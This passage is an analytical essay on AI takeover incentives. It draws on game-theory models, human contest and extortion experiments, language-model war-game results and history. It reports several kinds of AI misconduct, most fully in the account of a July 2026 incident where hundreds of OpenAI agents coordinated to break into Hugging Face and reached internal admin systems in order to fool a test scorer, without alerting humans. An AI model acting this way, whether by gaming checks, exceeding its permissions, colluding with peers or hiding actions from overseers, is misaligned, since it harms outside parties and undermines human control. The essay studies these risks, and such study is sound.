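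Humans could also make shutdown less bad for the AI. If they promised to keep a copy of it and run it later, the AI might value that promise at 50 steps of reward. With a 1% risk of shutdown, the most reward the AI would give up for a takeover that was certain to succeed would then fall from 49 steps to 24.

In this model, a partially motivated AI is one that has something to lose by fighting. Saklakov represents an aligned AI, one that shares human aims, by giving it an enormous penalty for confrontation. But in the main example, an aversion to harming humans worth just 50 steps of reward would be enough. Humans would also need to know that the AI had this aversion, or they might attack first. Saklakov points out that checking a complex AI's incentives exactly may be computationally infeasible.

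His figures give little reason to expect trade to keep the peace. At a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown, trade worth 3 per round is worth only about 150 in total. Trade would have to be worth about 100 per round to match the 5,000 from a successful attack. Contracts would therefore need to carry a much lower risk of shutdown than in his example.

### Whether humans would have anything to sell

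Trade can keep the peace only while humans have something the AI wants. Humans could sell resources at first, but those would eventually run out, leaving only labour to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that human labour could keep its value even if AI did every job better.

One argument that a more capable AI could gain from cooperating with humans relies on comparative advantage, the ability to do a task while giving up less than others would. For example, Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour, could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice still hires Betty, because doing the taxes herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI whose goal was to find as many prime numbers as possible might pay humans to maintain its servers so that it could use its own chips for mathematics.

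Whether an AI gains from trading with humans depends on which resource it is short of. Humans do not need AI chips to live, so an AI short of chips could gain by hiring humans and paying them in something it has plenty of. An AI short of energy would be competing with humans for it, and Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve.

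Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a wage people can live on. If new software let Alice finish her taxes in one minute, she would pay Betty at most about $17, even if that didn't cover Betty's rent. As an AI became faster at maintaining servers, it could likewise offer humans less and less for that work.

Comparative advantage explains why trading can be better than leaving each other alone, but not why it would be better than theft. An AI would weigh what it gains from human labour against what it could do with the land and energy people use.

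### Whether an AI would keep its promises

A deal in which the AI receives something now and does its part later also depends on its willingness to follow through. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* that an AI would not follow through. In their example, a young AI that humans could still shut down offers to use a good part of the universe's resources for human welfare if humans let it grow into a superintelligence.

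Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason to expect an AI to keep a deal with humans out of honour. People often keep promises even when cheating would benefit them, and Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to how humans happened to evolve. Reputation mattered among people who dealt with each other repeatedly, and a general dislike of cheating was easier to evolve than the ability to calculate when cheating was safe. Training an AI is a different process and probably won't produce the same dislike. Self-interest won't make the AI keep the deal either, because nobody can punish it once it is a superintelligence.

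Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI that could bind its future self and had good reason to. In one of their examples, a reckless rival is two months from building a superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and the first AI. The first AI would gain from an honest deal, but humans still couldn't tell a real commitment from a lie or a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the humans to someone buying a used car for $8,000 that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The purchase makes sense only if the chance that the car works is above 80%. Sellers who can tell that a buyer knows nothing about cars will bring out the broken ones.

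Two AI systems might cooperate more easily than a human and an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares describe work at MIRI on programs that can read each other's code before playing a one-off prisoner's dilemma. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and any two versions of FairBot cooperate with each other. Such programs can rely on each other without courts to enforce an agreement or future dealings to encourage cooperation. Humans can't do this with an AI because they don't understand its internal workings well enough to predict what it will do, let alone what a later superintelligence will do.

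Yudkowsky and Soares have a strong case against letting an AI become unstoppable in exchange for a later reward, but a much weaker one against small exchanges in which both sides deliver while humans can still respond to cheating. They accept that weaker AI systems may keep deals, but think the promise might not bind a more capable successor, much as adults don't feel bound by what they promised at age four. Salib and Goldstein's trades could therefore work for a time and then fail as the AI became more capable. If both sides foresaw this, they would know roughly when trade would end, and the incentive to attack could return before then.

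### When a stronger AI might prefer taxes to theft

An AI that never kept a promise might still find it unprofitable to destroy humans. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2025) assumes a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc that humans own. If humans can punish theft without losing too much themselves, the superintelligence buys the zinc. If they can't punish theft but can move to a rival superintelligence's territory, it may limit what it takes so that they stay.

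Humans who face a single superintelligence with no rivals can neither punish it nor leave. Let S be what it gets by stealing everything now, s what it gets in each later year when humans have little reason to produce, and T what it could get every year by taxing them. If its discount factor is δ, it prefers taxes when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose theft would bring the superintelligence 100 units this year and 10 a year afterwards, while taxes would bring 40 every year. It then prefers taxes if its discount factor is at least 0.67. At 0.9, the discounted total is 400 from taxes and 190 from theft. Humans survive because taxing them is worth more to the superintelligence than stealing from them, but they have no say in how much they pay.

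In Thompson's bleakest case, the superintelligence has only one chance to take anything. Humans can respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal, and offering to make more if the superintelligence pays in advance. Because it pays first, the trade doesn't depend on it keeping a promise. Suppose the zinc it gets from a trade is worth 50 to it, and it could get 40 by using its time elsewhere. It will pay in advance if it values a delayed unit at least 80% as much as an immediate one. Thompson takes the idea from research on trade between bandits and producers in precolonial west central Africa.

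Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can't impose sanctions, they have nowhere to go, and the superintelligence is short-sighted. But this conclusion depends on payoffs in which humans are still the best available source of zinc. If the superintelligence could replace them with machines and get 60 units a year instead of 10, it would gain more from theft than from a yearly tax of 40, however patient it was. Withholding output would also fail if the superintelligence wanted the land and not what people made on it.

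The models disagree about whether patience makes an AI safer:

| Model | What the AI gains by attacking | What it gives up | What patience favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saklakov | Lasting safety from shutdown | A one-time cost | Attack |
| Salib and Goldstein | A large immediate prize | Future trade | Peace |
| Thompson | Everything humans have now | Future taxes | Restraint |

In Saklakov's model, an AI with a discount factor of 0.5 never confronts humans, even if the risk of shutdown is 50% per step and a takeover carries no penalty. Thompson warns that making AI systems short-sighted could backfire, because they would have less reason to preserve what humans will produce later. Both conclusions follow from their assumptions. Patience helps humans only if the AI is better off in the long run with them than without them. Short-sightedness looks safer while an AI is weak and a takeover would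 take a long time, but it is dangerous in an AI that could seize everything at once.

### Proposals for deals with AI systems

Several recent proposals would rely less on controlling AI and more on mutual benefit. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that telling an AI to accept its designers' values or be destroyed would produce mistrust instead of alignment, and recommends a contract that benefits both sides. The argument starts from how a human would feel in the AI's place, which is weak evidence about an AI. Salib and Goldstein reach a similar conclusion without assuming that an AI has feelings. They reason that an AI that expects to be destroyed anyway has little reason to obey.

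*How to Count AIs* (2026) considers legal entities called "A-corps", through which AI systems could hold assets. The assets would give an AI something to lose, because courts could confiscate them or dissolve the A-corp. According to the paper, A-corps that profit from trade would also help stop rogue AI systems that threaten that trade. But these A-corps might find it more profitable to join the rogue systems.

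An AI could behave well while it accumulates wealth and then use that wealth to attack. *How to Count AIs* argues that such an AI would seek resources anyway, by less visible means. That is a reason to prefer open accounts to hidden ones, but courts can confiscate the AI's wealth only while they are stronger than it is. To keep AI from outgrowing the courts, Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems no right to improve themselves, to copy themselves without oversight, or to keep their activities fully private.

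More deals would be possible if AI systems had better ways to bind themselves. For instance, an AI could prove that it would erase private information after using it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the same ability could enable extortion and brinkmanship. An AI that could prove it would keep a promise might also be able to prove it would carry out a threat. Humans have no comparable way to bind themselves, so they would be at a disadvantage in any game of chicken with such an AI.

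## Laboratory experiments with people in unequal contests

Experimenters can test a model of conflict by paying people according to its rules and letting them decide how hard to fight. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith's *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (1998) tested the paradox of power this way. In this paradox, a poorer side gains on a richer one by putting a larger share of its resources into arms. In 24 experiments, 279 participants repeatedly chose between producing and fighting. Some kept the same partner, while others had a random partner each round.

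Durham and colleagues found support for the paradox. The amount of fighting was much closer to the Nash equilibrium prediction than to the cooperative outcome, which would have earned the group the most. Participants drifted somewhat towards cooperation, especially with a fixed partner, and they were further from the equilibrium in the sixteenth round than overall. Those who fought less than predicted tended to have partners who also fought less, so pairs may have been learning to cooperate.

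Such a drift helps both sides. In the earlier example with 140 and 60 units, each side arms with 50 in equilibrium and gets 50. If both armed with 40, each would get 60, as much as the poorer side could have made alone in safety. But the weaker participants in this test were only poorer than their rivals, so the result is weak evidence about rivals who fight better or care more about winning.

### Overspending and the wish to win

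When the prize is fixed from the start, people usually spend more than the equilibrium predicts. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, surveyed 30 experiments and found a median excess of 72%. In the equilibrium of Tullock's lottery, two equal players each spend a quarter of the prize and gain a quarter of it on average. If both spend 72% more than that, their average gain falls to 7% of the prize.

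One possible reason is that people enjoy winning. In an earlier experiment, *Experimental comparison of multi-stage and one-stage contests* (2010), Sheremeta offered a prize worth nothing, so any effort cost participants money. About 40% of them made an effort anyway.

When both sides value winning for its own sake, the weaker side wins more often but earns less money. Suppose the stakes are 1 for the weaker side and 4 for the stronger, the unit cost is 1, and winning is worth an extra 1 unit to each side. The weaker side's chance of winning rises from 20% to 29%, because the extra unit doubles its stake but adds only a quarter to its rival's. But its spending rises from 0.16 to 0.41, so on average it loses 0.12 units of money instead of gaining 0.04.

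Enjoyment of winning can't fully explain overspending, because winning should be just as enjoyable in two-player all-pay auctions, which don't reliably produce overspending. People's efforts also vary more than the equilibrium predicts, which suggests that some people make mistakes.

High average spending can hide how many weaker players give up. Müller and Schotter (2010), in *Workaholics and Dropouts in Organizations*, studied contests in which participants had different costs of effort. Many participants with high costs dropped out and those with low costs tried too hard, whereas theory predicted that effort would fall gradually as costs rose.

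### Attack and defence

Both sides in these contests want the same prize, but in other conflicts one side only wants to be left alone and can at best keep what it has. *Political games of attack and defence* (De Dreu, Pliskin and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments on a game of this second kind. An attacker and a defender each start with 10 units of money and decide, without seeing the other's choice, how much to spend on the fight. If the attacker spends more, it takes whatever the defender has left. Otherwise both keep what they haven't spent.

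In the game's only equilibrium, both sides choose at random. If they can spend only whole units, the probabilities are:

| Units spent | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 10% |
| 1 | 4% | 11% |
| 2 | 6% | 13% |
| 3 | 7% | 14% |
| 4 | 10% | 17% |
| 5 | 13% | 20% |
| 6 | 20% | 15% |

An attacker who never fights keeps 10 units, and one who fights also ends up with 10 on average. But the possibility of an attack costs the defender 60% of its money, leaving it with 4 units.

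People playing the attacker fight less often and spend less than those playing the defender, as predicted, but both spend more than they would in equilibrium. Some spend more than 6 units, which no player would do in equilibrium. De Dreu and colleagues report that attackers win about 30% of the time and that fighting wastes about 40% of the money, compared with 30% in the equilibrium above.

So a side that fights only to be left alone usually survives, but it uses up much of what it has. It would do better if it could show its defence in advance. If it visibly spends 5 units, an attacker would have to spend 6 to take the remaining 5, and so has no reason to attack. The defender then keeps 5 units instead of an average of 4.

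In theory, an attacker gains little from having more money than the defender. Against a defender with 10 units, an attacker never has reason to spend more than 6, so its best strategy is the same whether it has 7 units or 17. De Dreu and colleagues calculate that an attacker with two thirds more money than the defender has almost the same chance of success as one with a third less. This is a prediction, not an experimental result, and it doesn't cover an attacker whose units are each more effective.

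In these experiments, people who care about others' welfare spend less on attack but no less on defence. This concern therefore handicaps attackers but not defenders. Attackers are more likely to win if they lack it and aim to beat their opponent rather than earn as much as possible.

*In-group defense, out-group aggression, and coordination failures in intergroup conflict* (De Dreu, Gross and colleagues, 2016) finds that groups have a further problem with attacking, which is harder to coordinate than defending. In *Oxytocin promotes coordinated out-group attack during intergroup conflict in humans*, groups of three attackers who had taken a placebo beat groups of three defenders 22% of the time, below the predicted 32%. An AI system that could coordinate its copies perfectly would not have this problem.

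Attacking and defending groups both spent less than predicted in the oxytocin experiment, but more than predicted in *Environmental stress increases out-group aggression and intergroup conflict in humans*. Different predictions may partly explain this. The prediction in the oxytocin paper is that members of both groups spend about half of their money, whereas in the individual equilibrium above, attackers spend 26% and defenders 34%. In the stress experiment, attackers also raised their contributions from 7.8 to 11.0 units out of 20 when they might lose their own money by chance. Fighting may seem cheaper to people who could lose that money anyway.

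### Settling and striking first

Some experiments let participants avoid the fight. In *When parity promotes peace*, Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2014) allowed two contestants of unequal ability to toss a coin for the prize instead of fighting. The payoff formula for Tullock's lottery implies that the weaker side should always accept the coin toss, which is worth half of the prize, and that the stronger side should accept unless it would win the fight more than 71% of the time.

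As predicted, the coin toss prevented some fights between contestants of similar ability. It also prevented some fights between very unequal contestants, where the stronger side should have refused the toss. Some people evidently accept a settlement that is worth less to them than a fight. But the experimenters enforced the result, so the stronger side could not take the prize afterwards.

Fear can also make people attack when they have nothing to gain. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* uses a game in which either player can press a button that hurts the other and removes the other's chance to attack. If neither presses it, both keep all their money. In the study, 19% of participants attacked. An earlier study had found rates of 50% and 30% in two experiments.

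People struck first more often in the earlier study, where an attack took two thirds of the victim's money, than in the later one, where it took half. This may be because they had more to lose. The comparison is weak, because the two rates in the earlier study differed by 20 percentage points, and the lower one was only 11 points above the rate in the later study. If the pattern is real, a stronger side that meant no harm could still provoke the attack it fears by becoming more dangerous.

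### Resisting an extortioner

A stronger party might prefer to keep a weaker one working for an unfair share. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested how people respond to such treatment. Sixty students each played 60 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a computer program, without knowing that their opponent was a program. In each round, mutual cooperation paid each side 30 cents and mutual defection paid each side 10 cents. If only one side defected, it got 50 cents and the other side got nothing.

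The extortionate programs used a method that the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012. The harsher one never cooperated in the first round or after a round in which the student defected. After a round in which the student cooperated, it cooperated 69% of the time if it had also cooperated and 54% of the time if it had defected. By these figures, a student who always cooperated would earn about 19 cents a round and the program 37. This split is unfair, but the student would still earn more than the 10 cents from mutual defection.

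Most students didn't give in to extortion. They cooperated in 34% of rounds against extortionate programs, compared with 68% against generous ones, which cooperated readily and let their partners earn more. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion never cooperated. The harsher extortionate program earned 19 cents a round, more than its partners' average of about 13 cents but well below the possible 37. The most generous program earned 24 cents, and its partners earned 28.

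Students who resisted hurt the program more than themselves. Against the harsher program, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often lost about 1.1 cents a round, while the program lost 2.9. Hilbe and colleagues see this resistance as punishment, and more than half of the participants said that concern for equality had affected their decisions. Simple reciprocity could explain part of the resistance, since students cooperated 81% of the time after their opponent had cooperated and 22% of the time after it hadn't. The program couldn't learn from being punished, so the students lost money without improving how it treated them.

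Whether extortion is the better strategy also depends on what the stronger side wants. A player that wants to earn as much as possible should be generous to people like these students, while one that cares only about staying ahead should extort them, since the extortionate programs beat their partners. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* tested this by offering players a €10 bonus for outcompeting the others. These players extorted their partners and earned less from the game itself than generous players did, but the bonus more than made up for it. Their partners resisted too, but the extortioners didn't become more cooperative. Resistance therefore works best against an opponent that cares about its own losses, and may do little against one that only wants to win.

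### When only the stronger side can replace its partner

People give in more readily if refusing means losing their place. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016), one student played the same prisoner's dilemma separately with two others. In some groups, that student could replace either partner every ten rounds with a third person, who had been waiting and earning nothing. The replaced partner then had to wait.

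Only 1 of 17 central players extorted their partners when they couldn't replace them, compared with 13 of 29 when they could. The figures below are for groups with replacement:

| | Central player extorts | Central player doesn't extort |
|---|---|---|
| Central player cooperates | 37% of rounds | 52% of rounds |
| Partners cooperate | 59% | 52% |
| Central player earns per game | 27.1 cents | 22.1 cents |
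| Partners earn per game | 16.1 cents | 22.1 cents |

A few partners resisted, but the central player usually replaced them, and they then earned nothing. Resistance therefore cost them much more than it had cost the students in 2014, who could still earn 10 cents a round through mutual defection. In the experiment by Hauk and Nagel, described in the section on staying out, a reluctant player could refuse to play, whereas here the stronger player excluded partners as a punishment.

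The table may overstate the gains from extortion, because players weren't assigned to extort at random, and the definition of extortion requires the central player to cooperate less than the partners. Comparing groups with and without the option to replace partners is a fairer test. The option raised central players' earnings from 20.7 to 24.3 cents a game, but it didn't significantly change what their partners earned (18.8 cents without it and 19.4 with it). The threat of replacement led to more cooperation, and the stronger side kept most of the benefit. Slightly more than half of the central players chose not to extort their partners. A weaker side can't count on such restraint from a player that doesn't share human ideas of fairness.

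D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort in various settings but succeed only when extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium, so that both sides have a reason to continue. In other settings, their attempts just destroy cooperation. A weaker party would therefore benefit from protecting its fallback, because giving in becomes its best reply if refusing would leave it with nothing.

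### Small stakes and recoverable losses

The sums in these experiments are small. *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* used the attack and defence game in 51 countries and made each unit worth one minute of the local average wage, so a defender could lose at most ten minutes' pay. In the 2014 extortion experiment, students earned between about €8 and €17 on average for an hour of play, depending on the program, plus €10 for turning up. People who give up a few cents to win or to punish unfairness may not risk their livelihoods for either. But fear could also grow with the stakes, so larger sums wouldn't necessarily make people more peaceful.

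Most of the inequalities were also modest. Experimenters gave one player more money, lower costs or the right to replace a partner, but the players on both sides were people of similar intelligence. The programs in the 2014 experiment followed fixed rules and couldn't plan or study their opponents. None of these experiments included a rival that could find a move the weaker side had never considered.

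Participants also could not lose everything permanently. Defenders who lost one round of the attack and defence game had fresh money for the next. If a single defeat were final, a defender with a 70% chance of surviving each round would have a 34% chance of surviving three rounds and a 3% chance of surviving ten.

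## How AI systems behave in strategic games and incidents

Researchers can also put AI systems through strategic games and look for signs that they want nothing but power. Most of these studies test language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers can rarely infer a motive from a single choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player that wants only power and an ordinary selfish player both attack. Their choices would differ only once more power no longer helped the selfish player get anything else it wanted, and games seldom reach that point.

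### Choices in written dilemmas

*GT-HarmBench* is a set of 1,535 short scenarios about dangerous decisions, most of them built on the prisoner's dilemma (490), chicken (379) or the stag hunt (317). In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister and a rival state must each choose between limiting autonomous weapons and deploying them quickly. In the minister's role, Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose deployment.

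Each of 15 models played both sides of every story, so in effect it faced a copy of itself. A pair succeeded if its two choices produced the highest total payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, that requires both sides to cooperate. In chicken, the score often also counts games in which only one side yields. Pairs succeeded in 61% of all games, with large differences between models:

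| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 92% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 87% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 87% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 77% | 57% |

DeepSeek V3.2 almost never reached mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but did well in chicken. A selfish player who wants to avoid disaster would behave like this, but a committed type would not.

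Low scores in the stag hunt suggest distrust more than greed, because a player gains less by attacking a peaceful partner than by keeping the peace. GPT-5.2's score of 31% means each copy cooperated about 31% of the time if the two always chose alike, or about 56% if they chose independently. At either rate, a human would have had little reason to rely on GPT-5.2 in the earlier stag hunt, where the threshold was 50%.

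When different models played each other, success fell by about six percentage points, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss. But none of these games has a weaker side. Many of the stories also read like a person asking what to do, so a model's answer may reflect the advice it would give rather than how it would act for itself.

### What wording and promises change

The models became much less cooperative when researchers removed the stories and left only the payoffs. On average, they reached the Nash equilibrium, mutual attack, in 91% of the prisoner's dilemmas. Keeping the stories but adding the payoffs as numbers had a smaller effect. Success in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. It fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family and a few others, but hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o.

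A bare table of payoffs gives a player nothing to care about except its own score, so even a player with many aims might maximise it. Doing so need not mean that the models secretly want power. The stories mention people who could get hurt, and many models gave that some weight. Their partial motivation therefore depends partly on what the description brings to mind, which makes it a weak safeguard if somebody else writes the description.

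Researchers also added text to the stories saying that the two sides could exchange messages, sign contracts or follow a trusted mediator's advice. Among six models, adding the mediator raised the success rate from 62% to about 93%. This supports the idea that a shared signal could help humans and AI settle on peace, though only if both trust whoever sends it.

In the game of chicken, crashes rose from 6% of games to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts, because models that expected the other driver to swerve often drove straight on. A weaker side that promises to yield may likewise just persuade its opponent to stand firm.

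### Repeated games

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models in a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas against 240 known strategies, using the payoffs in the first section's table. The models did about as well as the best of those strategies. They tended to cooperate first, retaliate when the other player defected, and forgive.

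The study also compared the models with people, but this comparison is unreliable. It had only ten human participants, and the text and table contradict each other on whether people or models cooperated more after an opponent changed strategy. The table also gives average payoffs above 4, although a player who cooperates in about 80% of rounds can't average more than 3.4 per round in this game.

A 2025 study of nearly 32,000 decisions by Kenneth Payne of King's College London and Baptiste Alloui-Cros found larger differences between models. Payne recounts in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) that Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against hostile ones. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative, with disastrous results among hostile opponents. Together, the two studies suggest that a cooperative player has to be willing to retaliate but doesn't have to want victory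 above everything else.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In Payne's 2026 study, language models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, six between each pair of models and one for each model against itself. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

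Two studies from 2024 had already found that older models tended to escalate in war games, and in one of them the models were more aggressive than national security experts. The newer models also escalated readily:

- At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of games, and 76% of games reached the level of threats of strategic nuclear attack.
- All-out nuclear war happened three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, a random accident built into the simulation escalated a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2.
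- No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action that any of them took was a return to the starting line, which made up 6.9% of choices.
- After one side took a nuclear-level action, including threats, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

The rules may explain much of the refusal to concede that makes a player look like a committed type. Escalation won territory, and deaths did not affect who won. The models were also playing characters, including a dramatic, risk-tolerant leader, and some scenarios included a warning to the aggressor that the opportunity might not come again. A person given the same instructions might also have escalated, so the results could reflect the models' predictions of how such leaders behave rather than the models' own preferences.

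Role-play can't fully explain this behavior, because GPT-5.2 had the same rules and roles and usually held back when there was no deadline. It lost all four such games against other models, despite having more nuclear power. Its rivals had learned that it was unlikely to use that power. These games fit the pessimistic claim about partial motivation unusually well, although they offered no reward for restraint. When GPT-5.2 played itself, one side slowly lost territory, but neither used nuclear weapons in 40 turns, making this the only game without nuclear use.

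GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive when it had a deadline, winning six of eight games, and it lost all four games without one. If deadlines made no difference, there would be about a 3% chance that all four of those games would be among its six losses. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, and three of the four without one were against Claude, so time pressure may not be the whole explanation.

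GPT-5.2's change of behaviour shows the risk of judging a stronger party by its record. In one game it mostly held back for 18 turns, then launched a nuclear campaign just before the deadline. Gemini had noted that GPT-5.2 usually did less than it threatened, and predicted a conventional attack. It is unclear whether GPT-5.2 planned the surprise. A rival that has returned small gestures of restraint could also change course once it faces certain defeat.

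The findings may also go out of date quickly. Google and xAI withdrew two of the models in *GT-HarmBench* before its researchers could repeat their tests, and by July 2026 OpenAI was testing a newer model than GPT-5.2, which Payne used in his games.

### The Hugging Face attack of July 2026

That month, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools. OpenAI had been testing how well these agents could exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

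Two researchers from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They conclude in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the agents mainly wanted to find out how an automated scorer judged their test. Perhaps 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible to complete in the permitted way. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed the scorer would check their methods, and they hoped that Hugging Face held information that would help them fool the scorer.

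The agents apparently misunderstood the scorer. As the investigators understand it, the scorer didn't check methods, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Hundreds of agents therefore attacked an outside company to solve a problem that didn't exist. Even an AI with a harmless goal may not leave people alone, because it can be wrong about what the goal requires.

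The investigators looked at the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 wanted shared infrastructure or login details. That last figure fits the theoretical argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to gather resources.

But not all the agents valued access for its own sake. One that had coordinated much of the cheating seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once others found no connection between the company's systems and the test. A totally motivated player would have wanted to keep control of those systems anyway. Other agents' behaviour is harder to interpret, because some had gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system by 13 July and the investigators don't know what they did with it, if anything.

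The agents also showed some concern for other things. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part, another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset. But most carried on, including one that wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. The agents' other aims influenced their actions too little to make much practical difference to Hugging Face.

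An agent given an impossible task also has less to lose by breaking the rules. In the earlier takeover example, an AI that could achieve most of its goal lawfully had a strong reason not to attempt a takeover. An agent that expects to fail by every permitted route has no such reason, much like GPT-5.2 when it was losing near a deadline. Developers might reduce the temptation by rewarding agents that report an impossible task.

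The agents cooperated with each other far better than they respected the limits of their task. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the shared message board during the attack took part in it. Some deliberately risked failing their own test to gather information for the rest, and few seemed to free-ride. OpenAI had trained the agents to work together in some situations, which may partly explain their cooperation. In the laboratory experiments, groups of people struggled to coordinate attacks, but a weaker party shouldn't count on AI agents having the same difficulty.

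Agents at OpenAI had already gained control of the same kind of internal system in late June and left messages for one another. OpenAI erased the messages and restarted its tests on 7 July, but new agents were communicating again within a day.

All these conclusions about motive rest on what the agents wrote while they worked, which may not show what drove them. The agents wrote so much that Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. About 5% of the agents involved ran on that same model, and the investigators could not rule out that its analysis was misleading. They had no access to the unreleased model behind the other 95%, and the agreed scope left out how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models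 themselves, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and search the training data for earlier cases. It also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes.

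## Unequal wars and unilateral restraint in history

France ruled Indochina for more than 60 years with a local army of about 15,000 men. In 1954 it lost to Vietnamese guerrillas despite having almost 200,000 troops there, and half a million American troops later also failed in Vietnam. *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) explains such defeats by what each side stood to lose. The guerrillas could not invade France or the United States, so the war was limited for those countries but total for the people living under occupation.

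In a total war, a government puts winning ahead of every other aim. In a limited war, generals have to compete for money and men with everyone else who wants something from the state, and voters start to ask why they should pay higher taxes or send their sons. At the peak of the ground war in Vietnam, US troops there amounted to only about a quarter of 1% of the American population. The weaker side can win by attrition, surviving while it adds to the stronger side's losses and spending. It may not need to win battles. French forces crushed the rebels' organisation in Algiers, but their use of torture helped turn people in France against the war, and France gave up Algeria a few years later.

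The fighters in Mack's total wars need not have been totally motivated. Many presumably wanted land, safety and self-government, and victory mattered so much because all of these depended on it. In contest terms, they had a very large stake, which can make up for low capability.

Mack expects stronger powers to hold on when they have more to lose. The Soviet Union quickly crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and in Czechoslovakia in 1968 because it thought its own security depended on both. He also predicted that white settlers in Rhodesia and South Africa would be harder to beat than a far stronger country fighting overseas, since the settlers were fighting for their own survival. Both regimes held out for years but eventually negotiated a transfer of power, Rhodesia's in 1979 and South Africa's in the early 1990s. A side that thinks its survival is at stake may still settle if the deal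 lets it survive.

Mack assumes that the guerrillas avoided defeat and asks how they then won, so a weak party can learn little from his argument about its own chances of avoiding defeat.

### Win rates and strategies

Ivan Arreguín-Toft, a political scientist, counted how often the weaker side wins a war. He calls one side strong if its population multiplied by the size of its armed forces is at least ten times its opponent's, so a side with only 3.2 times the people and 3.2 times the soldiers qualifies. The win rates in the table come from Arreguín-Toft (2007), in *Obstacles to enduring peace in asymmetric conflicts*. The last column comes from an earlier version of the data with somewhat fewer wars.

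| Period | Number of wars | Weaker side won | Wars in which the two sides took opposite approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% | 16.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% | 22.2% |

*How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft 2001) explains the outcomes of unequal wars by whether the two sides take the same strategic approach. Direct strategies aim to destroy the enemy's armed forces, and indirect ones aim to break its will to fight. The weak side's indirect strategy is guerrilla warfare, and the strong side's is what the paper calls barbarism, meaning systematic attacks on civilians and other violations of the laws of war. The strong side won 76% of the wars in which both sides took the same approach. When they took opposite approaches, the weak side won 63%, and the wars lasted 4.9 years on average, compared with 2.7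 for same-approach wars.

Arreguín-Toft accepts that long wars wear down a strong country's political support, but he doesn't think strength predicts how much a country cares about winning. Britain fought two small Boer republics in southern Africa from 1899 to 1902 because it believed its whole empire depended on the sea route around the Cape. American leaders saw Vietnam as a test of their leadership of the free world. He also objects that, under Mack's theory, a large gap in power should always have produced the same half-heartedness, so the theory can't explain why weak sides win more often than they used to.

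His own theory explains little of that trend either. If the weak side had always won 24% of same-approach wars and 63% of opposite-approach wars, the increase in opposite approaches from 5.9% to 22.2% would have raised its overall win rate by about 6 percentage points, but the rate rose by 39. Something else must have changed, such as the spread of nationalism and modern small arms, or outside support for guerrillas during the Cold War.

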